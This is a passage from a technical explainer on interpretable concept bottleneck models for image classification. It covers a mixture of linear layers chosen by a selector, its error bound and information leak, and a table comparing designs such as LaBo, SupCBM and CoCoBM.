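where c stands for the concept scores and p(m | x) is the selector's probability for layer m. A person can read all M layers in advance, which is impossible when every image has its own weights. Enough linear layers can approximate any continuous function of the concepts, but the number may be enormous. The paper's bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/M^(2/n) for n concepts, so halving it takes 2^(n/2) times as many layers. That is 32 times as many for 10 concepts.

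The selector uses the image, not the concept scores, so its choice can also carry information that no concept expresses. A choice among four layers carries at most 2 bits, while identifying one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits, so having few layers to choose from keeps this leak small.

### The designs side by side

The last column of the table assumes that a user changes one number.

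| Design | Concepts that can count for a label | Does each label have its own scores? | Can the ratio between two labels' contributions change from image to image? | Labels that a correction reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary linear bottleneck | All | No | No | All |
| LaBo | All, although GPT-3 wrote them for separate labels | No | No | All |
| PS-CBM | All, although training ties each to certain labels | No | No | All |
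| SupCBM | Its own list | No | No, labels that list a concept get equal contributions | Those that list the concept |
| ALBM | Its own description of each attribute | Yes, because the descriptions differ | Yes, for the same attribute | One |
| CoCoBM | All that the matrix doesn't block | Yes, because the text includes the label's name | Yes | One |
| Self-explaining network | All | No | Yes, because the weights change | All |
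| Mixture of linear layers | All | No | Yes, when the selector picks another layer | All, but the choice of layer stays the same |
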